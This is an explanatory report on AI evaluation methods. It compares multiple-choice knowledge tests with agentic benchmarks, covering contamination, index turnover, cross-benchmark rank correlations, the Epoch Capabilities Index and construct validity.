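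Agentic suites can have faulty tests, environments or instructions, which are the equivalent of a wrong answer key. Some SWE-bench Verified tests, for example, rejected working repairs. Artificial Analysis has fixed several such faults in its own evaluations. Its version of the coding benchmark SciCode stopped programs after 60 seconds, so it failed correct but slow programs. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis raised the limit to 300 seconds and regraded the results.

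τ³-Banking, a simulation of customer service at a bank, had a more awkward fault. Its grader made mistakes on runs in which the agent had recovered from a setback. Short questions can't test recovery, so the grader was unreliable where the benchmark had most to offer. Artificial Analysis (2026) adopted a corrected version in August. Together with other grading changes made at the same time, it raised scores slightly and left the rankings mostly unchanged.

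A single faulty task also matters more in a small suite. It can move a model's score by 1.5 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks, but by less than a hundredth of a point on MMLU.

### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies, in a model's training data. A contaminated model can recall an answer it could not have worked out. MMLU was at risk of contamination from the start because its questions came from free online material. Akhtar and colleagues cite one analysis in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark samples, and another in which GPT-4 and Claude could fill in missing parts of real test questions suspiciously well.

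Wrong answer keys can help detect memorisation indirectly, because a model that works out the right answer should disagree with them. In most of the subjects with many errors, models agreed with the key less often on faulty questions than on sound ones. In professional law and formal logic, they agreed at least as often on the faulty ones, and Gema and colleagues suggest that the models had seen those questions in training. That explanation is reasonable for formal logic, where many keys are wrong, but weaker for law, because a model could reach the intended answer to a question that names no jurisdiction by assuming American law.

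A workplace task is harder to memorise because the model has to submit a whole report or spreadsheet. But a model that had seen the rubric would know what to include, which is nearly as useful as an answer key. Coding tasks from public projects are more exposed, since the original fix is online. A model can learn the fix in training or, as in Liu and Han's early runs, look it up during the test.

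The usual defence is to keep the tasks or their answers private. Private material accounted for 20% of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index by weight in the summer of 2026 and 60% by late October. This protection is limited because a tester who runs a model on its developer's servers has to send the developer the tasks.

It is also unclear how much contamination inflated scores on short questions. In October, Artificial Analysis revised AA-Omniscience, its test of factual recall, by removing the public questions and those that had become too easy, and adding new ones. Models scored an average of only two points lower on the revised version, so contamination had probably not raised their scores much. But a large part of the test was already private, so the result may not apply to a fully public benchmark such as MMLU.

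### Training for a known kind of task

A developer can prepare a model for a test without having the test items, by writing thousands of similar tasks and training the model on them. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI training, argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (2026) that AI companies know how to raise a model's score on a given benchmark much better than anyone knows how to design a good new one.

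Private test sets offer little protection against this. Zapier keeps the AutomationBench tasks used in the Intelligence Index private but publishes the benchmark's code. Artificial Analysis publishes a sample of AA-Briefcase. Outsiders need such material to check a benchmark, but developers can also use it to learn what to practise. Akhtar and colleagues suspect that long exposure to a fixed format explains why older benchmarks tend to be more saturated, though they acknowledge that their data can't establish the cause.

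Scores on agentic suites can rise quickly. When AutomationBench and Terminal-Bench 4.0 joined the Intelligence Index in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the best scores reported by Artificial Analysis on both, at 68.5% and 59.1% respectively. By 27 October, Gemini 4 Argon had reached 78% on AutomationBench and Kimi K3.1 Pro had reached 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. General progress and targeted training could explain these gains equally well.

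Kimi led Terminal-Bench 4.0, but on Terminal-Bench-Science, another command-line benchmark, it scored 34% while GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. Heavy training on ordinary command-line work could explain this pattern, but so could Kimi knowing less science.

This kind of training undermines a multiple-choice test more than a realistic one. Getting better at spotting implausible wrong answers is of little use to a model outside an exam. Practice at reconciling spreadsheets makes the model better at a job people want done, and a higher score partly reflects that improvement. However, readers may mistake the score for evidence about other kinds of office work, which the model may not have practised.

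### Turnover in the Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis regularly replaces benchmarks in its Intelligence Index when they no longer separate the best models, so the index's version history is a rough record of how long different tests stay useful.

| Date and version | Dropped | Added | Top score at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 (4.0) | MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience, CritPt | About 50 |
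| June 2026 (4.1) | IFBench, Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | 60 |
| Early September 2026 (4.2) | GPQA Diamond | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf | – |
| Later in September 2026 (4.3) | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | Terminal-Bench 4.0, AutomationBench-AA | 53 |
| October 2026 (5.0) | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR, Humanity's Last Exam | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond | 58 |

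In January, changing the tests lowered the top score from 73 to about 50, VentureBeat reported. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 in August and 51 in September, although the model hadn't changed. A score on this index is meaningful only with the index's version number.

Multiple-choice tests did disappear from the index. MMLU-Pro left in January 2026, and Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond in September because models had saturated it. But GPQA had been in use for nearly three years, since its release in November 2023. The agentic tests Terminal-Bench Hard and τ²-Bench Telecom lasted nine months in the index, and their successors lasted three months. IFBench, which checks whether a model's free-text answers follow precise instructions, lasted ten months before Artificial Analysis removed it for saturation.

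These lifetimes overstate how quickly agentic tests stop being useful. Models improved faster in 2026 than in 2024, which shortened the useful life of every kind of test. Artificial Analysis also made some of the changes for other reasons. It replaced Terminal-Bench Hard and τ²-Bench Telecom with versions that were more robust and realistic as well as harder, and it replaced τ³-Banking partly to cover a wider range of business software and add a private test set. Still, the record contains no evidence that agentic tests stay useful for longer.

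Extreme difficulty doesn't guarantee that a benchmark will stay useful for long, either. CritPt is the index's set of research-level physics problems. In January, the best model, GPT-5.2, scored 11.5%. By October, seven models had each solved 30 of the 70 problems in all five attempts, so Artificial Analysis kept only the other 40, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 72%. If Astra can also solve the 30 easier ones, it would score about 84% on the full set. The January and October results aren't strictly comparable, because CritPt's designers had revised the problems and the October models could run code. Still, most of the room for improvement disappeared in ten months.

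### Why short knowledge questions stayed

Version 5 has nine components, and Artificial Analysis lists none of them as multiple choice. (It still runs a multilingual version of MMLU, but reports those results separately.)

| Component | Weight | What the model produces | Best score at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | Business documents | 1812 (Elo) |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Changes to real software projects | 46% |
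| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Results of scientific work in a command line | 63% |
| AA-Omniscience | 15% | Short factual answers | 48 (own index) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Results of technical work in a command line | 67% |
| CritPt, hard subset | 10% | Numbers, formulas or short functions | 72% |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | Short answers | 68% |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Changes in simulated business software | 78% |
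| GDP.pdf | 5% | Written answers about long documents | 33% |

The index has kept two sets of short questions. One reason to keep one of them, AA-Omniscience, is that it measures how often a model declines to answer instead of giving a wrong answer. A four-option test can't measure this if the model has to pick an option. In January, according to VentureBeat, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, 54%, but its hallucination rate was 88%, meaning that it gave wrong answers to 88% of the questions it didn't get right and declined the rest. It was therefore wrong on about 40% of all the questions and declined only 6%. Claude Opus 4.5 was right on fewer questions, 43%, but declined about 24%. On AA-Omniscience's own index, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, the two models were only three points apart.

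Short knowledge questions can also still separate the best models. HLE-Diamond is a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam with 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on the reasoning half, but 58% and 50% on the knowledge half. That eight-point gap is about 2.5 standard errors by the usual formula, so it is unlikely to be luck. Astra led Opus by four points on Terminal-Bench-Science, but that is only about half a standard error because the benchmark has just 70 tasks.

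## Do the two kinds of benchmark rank models alike, and can their scores share one scale?

Question-answering benchmarks and agentic tasks rank models similarly when the comparison spans several years of progress. The rankings agree less for models released at about the same time, which are the ones people usually choose between. Both kinds of score can be put on one scale, but it is better for tracking progress over years than for distinguishing closely matched models.

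### How closely the rankings agree

A rank correlation measures how similarly two benchmarks order the same models. It is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Epoch AI calculated it for every pair in a set of benchmarks from its database and found a median of 0.73.

Benchmarks from different categories agreed nearly as well as benchmarks from the same category. However, Epoch AI gives the two figures in opposite orders in two places. Its summary has 0.68 for different categories and 0.79 for the same category, while its analysis has them the other way round. The summary's order fits the surrounding text better, and the gap is 0.11 either way. (Epoch AI also gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in the other.)

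These figures are only indirect evidence about the two kinds of benchmark, because the categories were mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", which don't separate short questions from long tasks. Some pairs of benchmarks may also have had as few as five models in common. With five models, a correlation of 0.73 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.4 to 0.98. The median correlation across more than 100 pairs is much less noisy than the correlation for any single pair, though.

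Researchers can also analyse all the benchmarks together. Principal component analysis looks for the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. If this first component has a large share of the variation, the benchmarks have a strong general factor, a single statistical dimension behind many different scores. When K benchmarks all have the same correlation r with each other, the share is

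(1 + (K − 1)r)/K

Ten benchmarks with correlations of 0.73 would give a share of 76%, and ten unrelated benchmarks would give 10%.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyzes benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, filling the gaps with estimates based on similar models. The first component accounts for about half of the variation in scores. All its large weights are positive and fairly similar, such as 0.30 for GPQA Diamond and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified, so a model that did well on one tended to do well on the other.

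Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks run by Artificial Analysis. They found one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation and had a correlation of more than 0.76 with every benchmark.

Zhu (2026) makes the most direct comparison in *One Capability or Many?*, using Artificial Analysis' July 2026 results on twelve benchmarks. Eight of them test academic knowledge, scientific coding, retrieval from long texts and instruction following. Zhu calls the other four "economic" because they represent professional or agentic work. They include GDPval, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and the bank simulation τ³-Banking. Scores on all twelve were available for 96 configurations. Each configuration is a model at one effort setting, so some models appear several times.

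Every pair of benchmarks had a positive rank correlation, averaging 0.79, and the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variation. The economic benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other.

### Where the rankings differ

After removing general capability, Epoch AI found a second, much smaller component. Its weights were positive for agentic tests, including two of computer use and one of simulated office work, and negative for two tests of visual understanding and the hardest part of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness".

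This component separates agentic tasks from mathematics and vision, not from question sets in general. It was only borderline significant when Epoch AI compared it with components from random data. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones from the same companies may have different strengths.

*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) found much less agreement. It compared up to 12 models' scores on MMLU and other short tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding with their scores on agentic benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. Most of the correlations were weak, and most were negative. Six models scored between 86% and 88% on MMLU, but their scores on SWE-bench Verified were spread over 30 points.

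These results don't show that the two kinds of ability are unrelated. The short tests measured each model's base version, before the developer trained it to follow instructions and use tools, while the agentic tests measured the finished model. The later training could have caused many of the differences. Most of the scores also came from developers' own reports, and there were only 12 models. Even with no true correlation, a sample that small would often show one as low as −0.5 or as high as 0.5.

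Qin and colleagues also wrote their own test by turning records of agents' work into multiple-choice and text-completion questions. A typical question gives the steps an agent has taken so far and asks for the best next step. Scores on these questions had a strong positive correlation with scores on SWE-bench Verified. Some of the questions use SWE-bench problems, which probably raised the correlation, but a separate set about web research also correlated strongly. A short format can therefore rank models similarly to an agentic test if the questions are about the right kind of work.

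Gupta, Konan and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *AgentVQA* with 1,000 multiple-choice questions about images and videos. The questions come from settings such as websites, games and robotics. For example, a model might have to choose where to tap on a phone screen to complete a task. For a subset of the 22 models tested, the ranking had a correlation of 0.67 with MMMU-Pro (questions about images), 0.59 with GPQA Diamond and 0.44 with ChartQA-Pro (questions about charts).

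All four of these tests consist of questions, so the differences must come mostly from their content or from chance. Gupta and colleagues used only 150 GPQA Diamond questions, so a score of 85% has a standard error of about three points. Scores on their spatial planning questions correlated much more strongly with scores on SpatialWorld, a benchmark in which models act in a simulated environment, with a correlation of 0.895 across 12 models.

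| Comparison | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, pairs of benchmarks | At least 5 per pair | Median rank correlation of 0.73 |
| Epoch AI, benchmarks since 2023 | Models with at least 8 scores | First component about 50% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues, 10 benchmarks | 156 | One factor with 75% |
| Zhu, 8 academic and 4 economic benchmarks | 96 configurations | Average rank correlation of 0.79 |
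| Qin and colleagues, short tests and agentic tests | Up to 12 | Weak, mostly negative correlations |
| Gupta and colleagues, agentic questions and three other question sets | A subset of 22 | Rank correlations of 0.44 to 0.67 |

### Why the choice of models matters

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the range of models in each comparison. The scores below are invented and cover eight models, four of them released in 2026.

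| Model | Released | Question set | Agentic tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2022 | 30% | 2% |
| B | 2023 | 50% | 6% |
| C | 2024 | 65% | 15% |
| D | 2025 | 78% | 28% |
| E | 2026 | 93% | 62% |
| F | 2026 | 94% | 70% |
| G | 2026 | 95% | 58% |
| H | 2026 | 96% | 66% |

For all eight models, the rank correlation is 0.88. For the four from 2026, it is 0. The usual formula, when no models tie, is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

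where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. Models A to D have the same rank on both tests. Models E to H differ by 1, 2, 2 and 1 places, so Σd² is 10 whether or not the older models are included. With n = 4, the formula gives 1 − 60/60 = 0, and with n = 8 it gives 1 − 60/504 ≈ 0.88. The older models add no information about which 2026 model is better, but they make the two tests look as though they agree.

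Statisticians call this effect range restriction, and Epoch AI points out that it affects its own correlations. Results for METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete, cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any benchmark would put those two models in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

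A narrower choice of models can even reverse a correlation. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) compared the competition problems in MATH with MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. The correlation was about 0.5 across 4,576 models on Hugging Face's leaderboard, but −0.64 in a selected group of 188. Sha and Zhao attribute the negative correlation to differences in model size. Other pairs were much more stable. MMLU-Pro and BBH, a set of difficult BIG-bench tasks, had a correlation of 0.96 overall and at least 0.88 in every group they examined.

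Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tracked the general factor over time on MMLU, two mathematics tests and a coding test. For eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation in scores, and the average correlation between tests was 0.90. For models released from September 2024 onwards, these fell to 64% and 0.43. Krakauer suggests that models had begun to specialise, but the later group contains only four models, too few to establish a trend.

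Chance can also make benchmarks rank the leading models differently. At a score of 96%, GPQA Diamond has a standard error of about 1.4 points, which is larger than the gaps between many leading models. If luck largely determines their order on one test, that order can't closely match their order on another, even if both tests measure the same ability. A low correlation between two benchmarks' scores for the leading models could therefore mean that the models have different strengths, or only that one benchmark is saturated. Changing the answer format can also be enough to reorder closely matched models.

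### Is there a separate agentic ability?

If newer models are better at everything, a general factor could appear just because the sample contains old and new models. To check this, Zhu predicted each model's score on each benchmark from its release date, then analysed how far the actual scores were above or below the predictions. In the original scores, the largest of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared. After the adjustment, its share fell by 14.9 percentage points, to about 60%.

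Krakauer made a similar adjustment for 19 models on five benchmarks, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. A strong general factor remained in both studies. The adjustment may also remove too much, since newer models really are more capable and benchmarks should measure that progress.

Zhu decided before the analysis that evidence of a separate economic factor would require all four economic benchmarks to depend more on that factor than on any other after the date adjustment. Not all four did, so this test gave no support for a distinct agentic ability.

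In a second test, Zhu examined whether a single general score was enough to predict performance. Zhu hid the results of each economic benchmark in turn and predicted them from the other eleven benchmarks, once with a single general factor and once with three factors. With the best-performing prediction method, three factors reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). The improvement is real but small, since Zhu had scaled the scores to have a variance of 1. Prediction methods based on decision trees did better with the single factor.

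Three factors also predicted the eight academic benchmarks better. Models therefore seem to differ in more than one way, but these differences don't match the division between academic questions and professional tasks. Zhu predicted each economic benchmark with scores from the other three still available. Hiding all four together would have better tested whether academic scores alone are enough to predict them.

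The number of factors also depends on the statistical rule that researchers use to count them. Zhu cites one study that found three factors in 29 models and another that found eight in 60. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work that found two: a general factor that explains 65.6% of the variation, and a narrower one for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. These studies often find a general factor, but there is no agreed list of narrower abilities.

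### One ability or many separate improvements

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In the "deep" explanation, one underlying ability affects performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" explanation, models have many separate abilities and developers have to work on each one. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do everything, and large companies can afford to train for it.

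The two explanations predict nearly the same benchmark scores, so a strong first component doesn't show which is right. Claudiness is weak evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data also supports that explanation, although the training could improve other abilities too.

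Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that they are unlikely to have practised. Haznitrama and colleagues' own benchmark comes fairly close. It adapts three psychological tests designed for people, including one in which the model sorts cards by a rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, the average score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, as the deep explanation would predict. But the correlation was only 0.09 for the image version of one of the other tests, in which the model completes an abstract pattern. Ten models are too few to settle the question, especially when they range from weak to strong.

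Psychologists have argued about a similar question in people for more than a century. Krakauer notes that a first component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in human test scores, and researchers still disagree about whether it reflects a single mental ability or only summarises many overlapping ones. The higher figures for AI models don't settle the question, since the models share much of their training data and developers deliberately improve them on known benchmarks.

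The explanation matters to anyone who wants to use a cheap question set in place of an expensive agentic test. If one underlying ability drives both scores, the substitution should keep working for new models and new tasks. If developers are improving many abilities separately, it will work only while they keep training for both kinds of test. In that case, a company that stopped working on factual recall to focus on coding agents could break the pattern with its next model.

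### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores

A score of 90% on one test and 60% on another can't be compared directly, because a percentage depends on the difficulty of the test as well as the ability of the model. The 60% could easily be the better result if that test is harder. Other differences between tests also affect the percentages, such as the chance of guessing correctly or a rule that an answer must meet every criterion.

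The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) tries to solve this by estimating the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Their formula is

expected score = logistic(slope × (capability − difficulty))

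where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A benchmark's difficulty is the capability at which a model should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point.

A program adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes until the expected scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models link their tests. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty would not change the expected scores, so Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, to 0. They also set its slope to 1 to fix the size of the units.

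On this scale, GPT-5 with high reasoning effort has a capability of 2.65. Take an invented question set with a difficulty of 1.55 and a slope of 2, and an invented agentic benchmark with a difficulty of 2.55 and a slope of 4. GPT-5's expected scores are:

- Question set: logistic(2 × (2.65 − 1.55)) = logistic(2.2) ≈ 90%
- Agentic benchmark: logistic(4 × (2.65 − 2.55)) = logistic(0.4) ≈ 60%

Both scores correspond to the same capability. The agentic score is 30 points lower because that benchmark is harder, not because GPT-5 is worse at agentic work than at answering questions. The table adds two older models, again using Ho and colleagues' capability estimates and the invented benchmarks.

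| Model | Capability | Question set | Agentic benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 61% | 4% |
| o1 (high effort) | 2.28 | 81% | 25% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 2.65 | 90% | 60% |

GPT-4o scores 61% on the question set and GPT-5 scores 60% on the agentic benchmark, although GPT-5 is far more capable. The same increase in capability, from o1 to GPT-5, adds 9 points on the question set and 35 on the agentic benchmark. Someone who looked only at the percentages might wrongly conclude that agentic ability had improved almost four times as much as question-answering ability.

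The curve also shows why very high scores carry little information. On the invented question set, a rise from 96% to 98% corresponds to a gain of 0.36 units of capability. The best models in Ho and colleagues' data gained about 0.55 units a year, so that rise represents about eight months of progress. On a test the size of GPQA Diamond, it amounts to only four more correct answers.

Epoch AI rescales the results for its published index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A model needs scores on at least four benchmarks to be included. As with Elo ratings, only the differences between values are meaningful.

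### What one number leaves out

The formula assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. Every benchmark has a positive slope, so a model with higher capability has a higher expected score on all of them. The index therefore can't represent one model being better at answering questions and another at agentic work, and it treats any such difference as error.

Some of these errors have a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its capability predicted, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models tended to do better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues see this as weak evidence that the developers had different priorities. Overall the fit was good. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the predicted scores accounted for an average of roughly 71% of the variation in the actual scores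 (R² = 0.71).

The weaker the correlation between two benchmarks, the less well any single number can represent both. If their correlation is r, no weighted average of the two can correlate above √((1 + r)/2) with both. This limit is 0.93 for Epoch AI's median correlation of 0.73, and 0.42 for the −0.64 in Sha and Zhao's selected group. Even two uncorrelated benchmarks can each have a correlation of 0.71 with their average, so an index's high correlation with its own components, such as the ECI's median of 0.90, is weaker evidence than it seems.

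Several other assumptions affect the results:

- The curve runs from 0% to 100%, so it makes no allowance for guessing or for faulty answer keys.
- The method uses each benchmark's average score, not the answers to individual questions. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence.
- Many of the scores come from outside sources that used different scaffolds.
- The index depends on which benchmarks Epoch AI includes. Ho and colleagues think their selection leaned towards mathematics and reasoning.

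The index also needs scores between 0 and 1, so Epoch AI leaves out benchmarks that report Elo ratings. This rules out the published ratings from AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA, two of the evaluations least like MMLU.

Epoch AI partly addresses the first problem with separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a value of 160 for mathematics and 155 overall did as well on the mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with an overall value of 160. This helps identify specialist models, but a model gets a value for a field only if it has usable scores on at least two benchmarks in that field.

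### Four abilities and human baselines

A single score works even less well for comparing models with people, because people can beat models on one test and lose to them on another, and a single ranking can't show both. Most people find the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI easy but do little better than chance on GPQA's science questions, while many models have done well on GPQA and poorly on ARC-AGI.

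A four-dimensional version of the index, from late summer 2026, replaces the single capability with four abilities. Each benchmark has its own weight for each ability, as well as a difficulty and a minimum score for guessing. Its formula has the form

expected score = c + (1 − c) × logistic(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ − d)

where c is the score from guessing, a₁ to a₄ are the test-taker's abilities, w₁ to w₄ are the benchmark's weights and d is its difficulty. One model can now have a higher expected score on GPQA Diamond and another a higher one on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench. Strength in one ability can still make up for weakness in another, which may be unrealistic for tasks that require both.

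The researchers named the abilities after the benchmarks that depended on them most:

| Ability | Typical benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI and a test of visual physics |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index |
| Older question answering | BoolQ, OpenBookQA |

This version predicts held-out scores much better than a single number does. Unlike Zhu's analysis, it has a separate agentic dimension, but it relies on stronger assumptions. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, about six per test-taker. Without added constraints, repeated runs of the program produced different sets of abilities. The researchers therefore required human experts to be at least as good as generalists on all four abilities, and set the program to favor results in which each new release in a model family improves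 on the last. With both constraints, all ten runs produced the same abilities, though four placed the human groups differently.

The human groups range from average people to committees of specialists, and the program treats each one as another test-taker. At the end of August, the best models were ahead of every group on scientific knowledge and reasoning. On agentic capabilities they were about level with skilled generalists, and on fluid intelligence they were probably ahead of average people but behind experts. The fluid intelligence estimate is probably out of date, because it predates GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on the newer ARC-AGI-3. People also ranked ahead of models on older question-answering benchmarks, but only because nobody had run recent models on them.

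Human baselines can make percentages easier to compare even without a statistical model. Specialists score about 81% on GPQA Diamond but 43% on the chemistry part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons. A model that scored 60% on both would be well below the specialists on GPQA Diamond and well above them on WMDP chemistry.

A comparison with human performance is only as reliable as the human data. MMLU's expert figure is an estimate, and the professionals in GDPval worked without AI. Changing the people, their time limit or their tools would change the baseline. Beating the baseline also means different things on different tests. On WMDP, a model can beat a specialist by recalling a wider range of facts, since few chemists remember every branch of their subject, while on GDPval it has to produce work that another professional prefers.

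*FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended computer science research tasks, adapts Epoch AI's method to compute its index. Instead of a raw score, it uses the margin by which an agent's solution beats or falls short of a human reference solution. It also records which of a task's measures the agent beat the reference on, so a near miss counts for more than a complete failure. A task's difficulty is the index value at which an agent passes half the time. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first, followed by GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and ranking by pass rate gave almost the same order.

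METR's time horizon measures tasks by how long they take a human, then finds the length at which a model succeeds at a given rate. An answer in hours is easier to understand than an index value of 150. However, as *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out, Epoch AI can combine many more benchmarks because it doesn't tie its index to an outside measure such as human completion time. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates closely tracked the logarithm of the time horizon, with an R² of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for GPQA Diamond alone. Both measures rose steeply over the years covered, so part of that agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones.

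## Which kind of benchmark better predicts performance in real use?

Realistic tasks usually better predict whether a model can do a particular kind of work, but they can greatly overstate how often it will succeed. Question-answering benchmarks are weaker evidence of this ability, but they take little effort to run and can reveal what a model doesn't know. Either kind of benchmark can correctly predict which of two models will be more useful and still give a badly wrong estimate of how useful each will be.

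### The parts of construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers have to infer traits such as personality from people's answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) describes several parts of construct validity, which apply differently to the two kinds of benchmark.

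| Part | What it requires | Question-answering benchmark | Broad capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face validity | The test looks like a sensible measure | Good for knowledge, poor for work | Good for work |
| Content validity | The test covers every important aspect of the ability | Many subjects, one activity | Several activities, few examples of each |
| Ecological validity | The test resembles the real setting | Low, except for exams | Higher, but usually without clients or colleagues |
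| Predictive validity | Scores predict performance outside the test | Seldom checked | Seldom checked, with mixed results |
| Convergent validity | Scores agree with other tests of the same ability | Usually good | Usually good |
| Discriminant validity | Scores don't agree as closely with tests of other abilities | Often weak | Often weak |

Both kinds of benchmark have poor discriminant validity, meaning they have trouble separating one ability from another, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. A high score on a "planning" test may reflect planning ability or just a generally strong model.

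Validity also depends on what people use a benchmark's scores to claim. Apart from the faulty ones, MMLU's law questions are a reasonable test of whether a model can pass a law exam, but a poor test of whether it can draft a contract, since no question involves drafting. A test can also look realistic without being valid. For example, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks.

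### The review of 445 benchmarks

Bean's team, led from Oxford, studied how often benchmark designers check any of this. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. Twenty-nine specialists then recorded what each benchmark claimed to measure, what tasks it used, how it scored them and what evidence supported the claim.

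About 78% of the papers defined the ability they wanted to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Just over half (53.4%) offered some evidence of construct validity, and 31.2% compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

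Another common weakness was using whatever data was easy to get. Such data supplied all the items in 12.3% of the benchmarks and some of the items in another 27%. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam. Because students take it without calculators, its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score poorly predicts how well it handles larger numbers.

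These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review ends in 2024 and covers only conference papers, so it misses GDPval and most of the other agentic suites now in use. A benchmark can predict real performance well even if its designers never checked, but without that check there is little reason to assume it does.

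### Estimating abilities behind the scores

One way to deal with imperfect benchmarks is to treat their scores as noisy evidence of a few hidden abilities, then use those abilities to make predictions. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* takes this approach. It is a master's thesis by Ryan Kearns, who also worked on the review, and appeared as a paper in February 2026.

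Kearns argues that existing methods confuse a model's abilities with its size. Larger models do better on almost everything, so a statistical program that looks for a hidden ability tends to find the number of parameters instead. The "structured capabilities model" therefore has two layers:

- ability = (effect of size) × log(number of parameters) + other influences
- score = (weights × abilities) + measurement error

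A formula first straightens the S-shaped curve between ability and percentage correct. Kearns fitted the model to results on 19 sets of reasoning questions from BIG-bench Hard. A standard factor analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the question sets shared. In the new model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

Most of that change seems to come from straightening the curve. When Kearns straightened the curve but left size out, the shares were almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The result therefore only weakly supports the argument about size.

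Kearns then tested prediction by hiding one question set at a time, estimating models' abilities from the other 18, and predicting how the best fifth of models would do on the hidden set. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an established rival method and 3.56 for a prediction from model size alone. Kearns's method did better than the rival on 12 of the 19 sets, but the difference was not statistically significant, and a single set accounted for about 70% of the average advantage. Every hidden set also consisted of short questions, and predicting results on one question set from others is much easier than predicting what happens when people use a model.

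### Medical advice with a person involved

Bean also led a trial, first published in 2025, of how well language models help the public decide what to do about symptoms. The 1,298 participants in the UK read cases written by doctors, such as a young man who gets a sudden, severe headache on a night out. They had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from treating the problem at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group whose members used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

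| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full case | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | At most 34.5% | At most 44.2% |
| People without one | 47.0% | No worse than people using a model |

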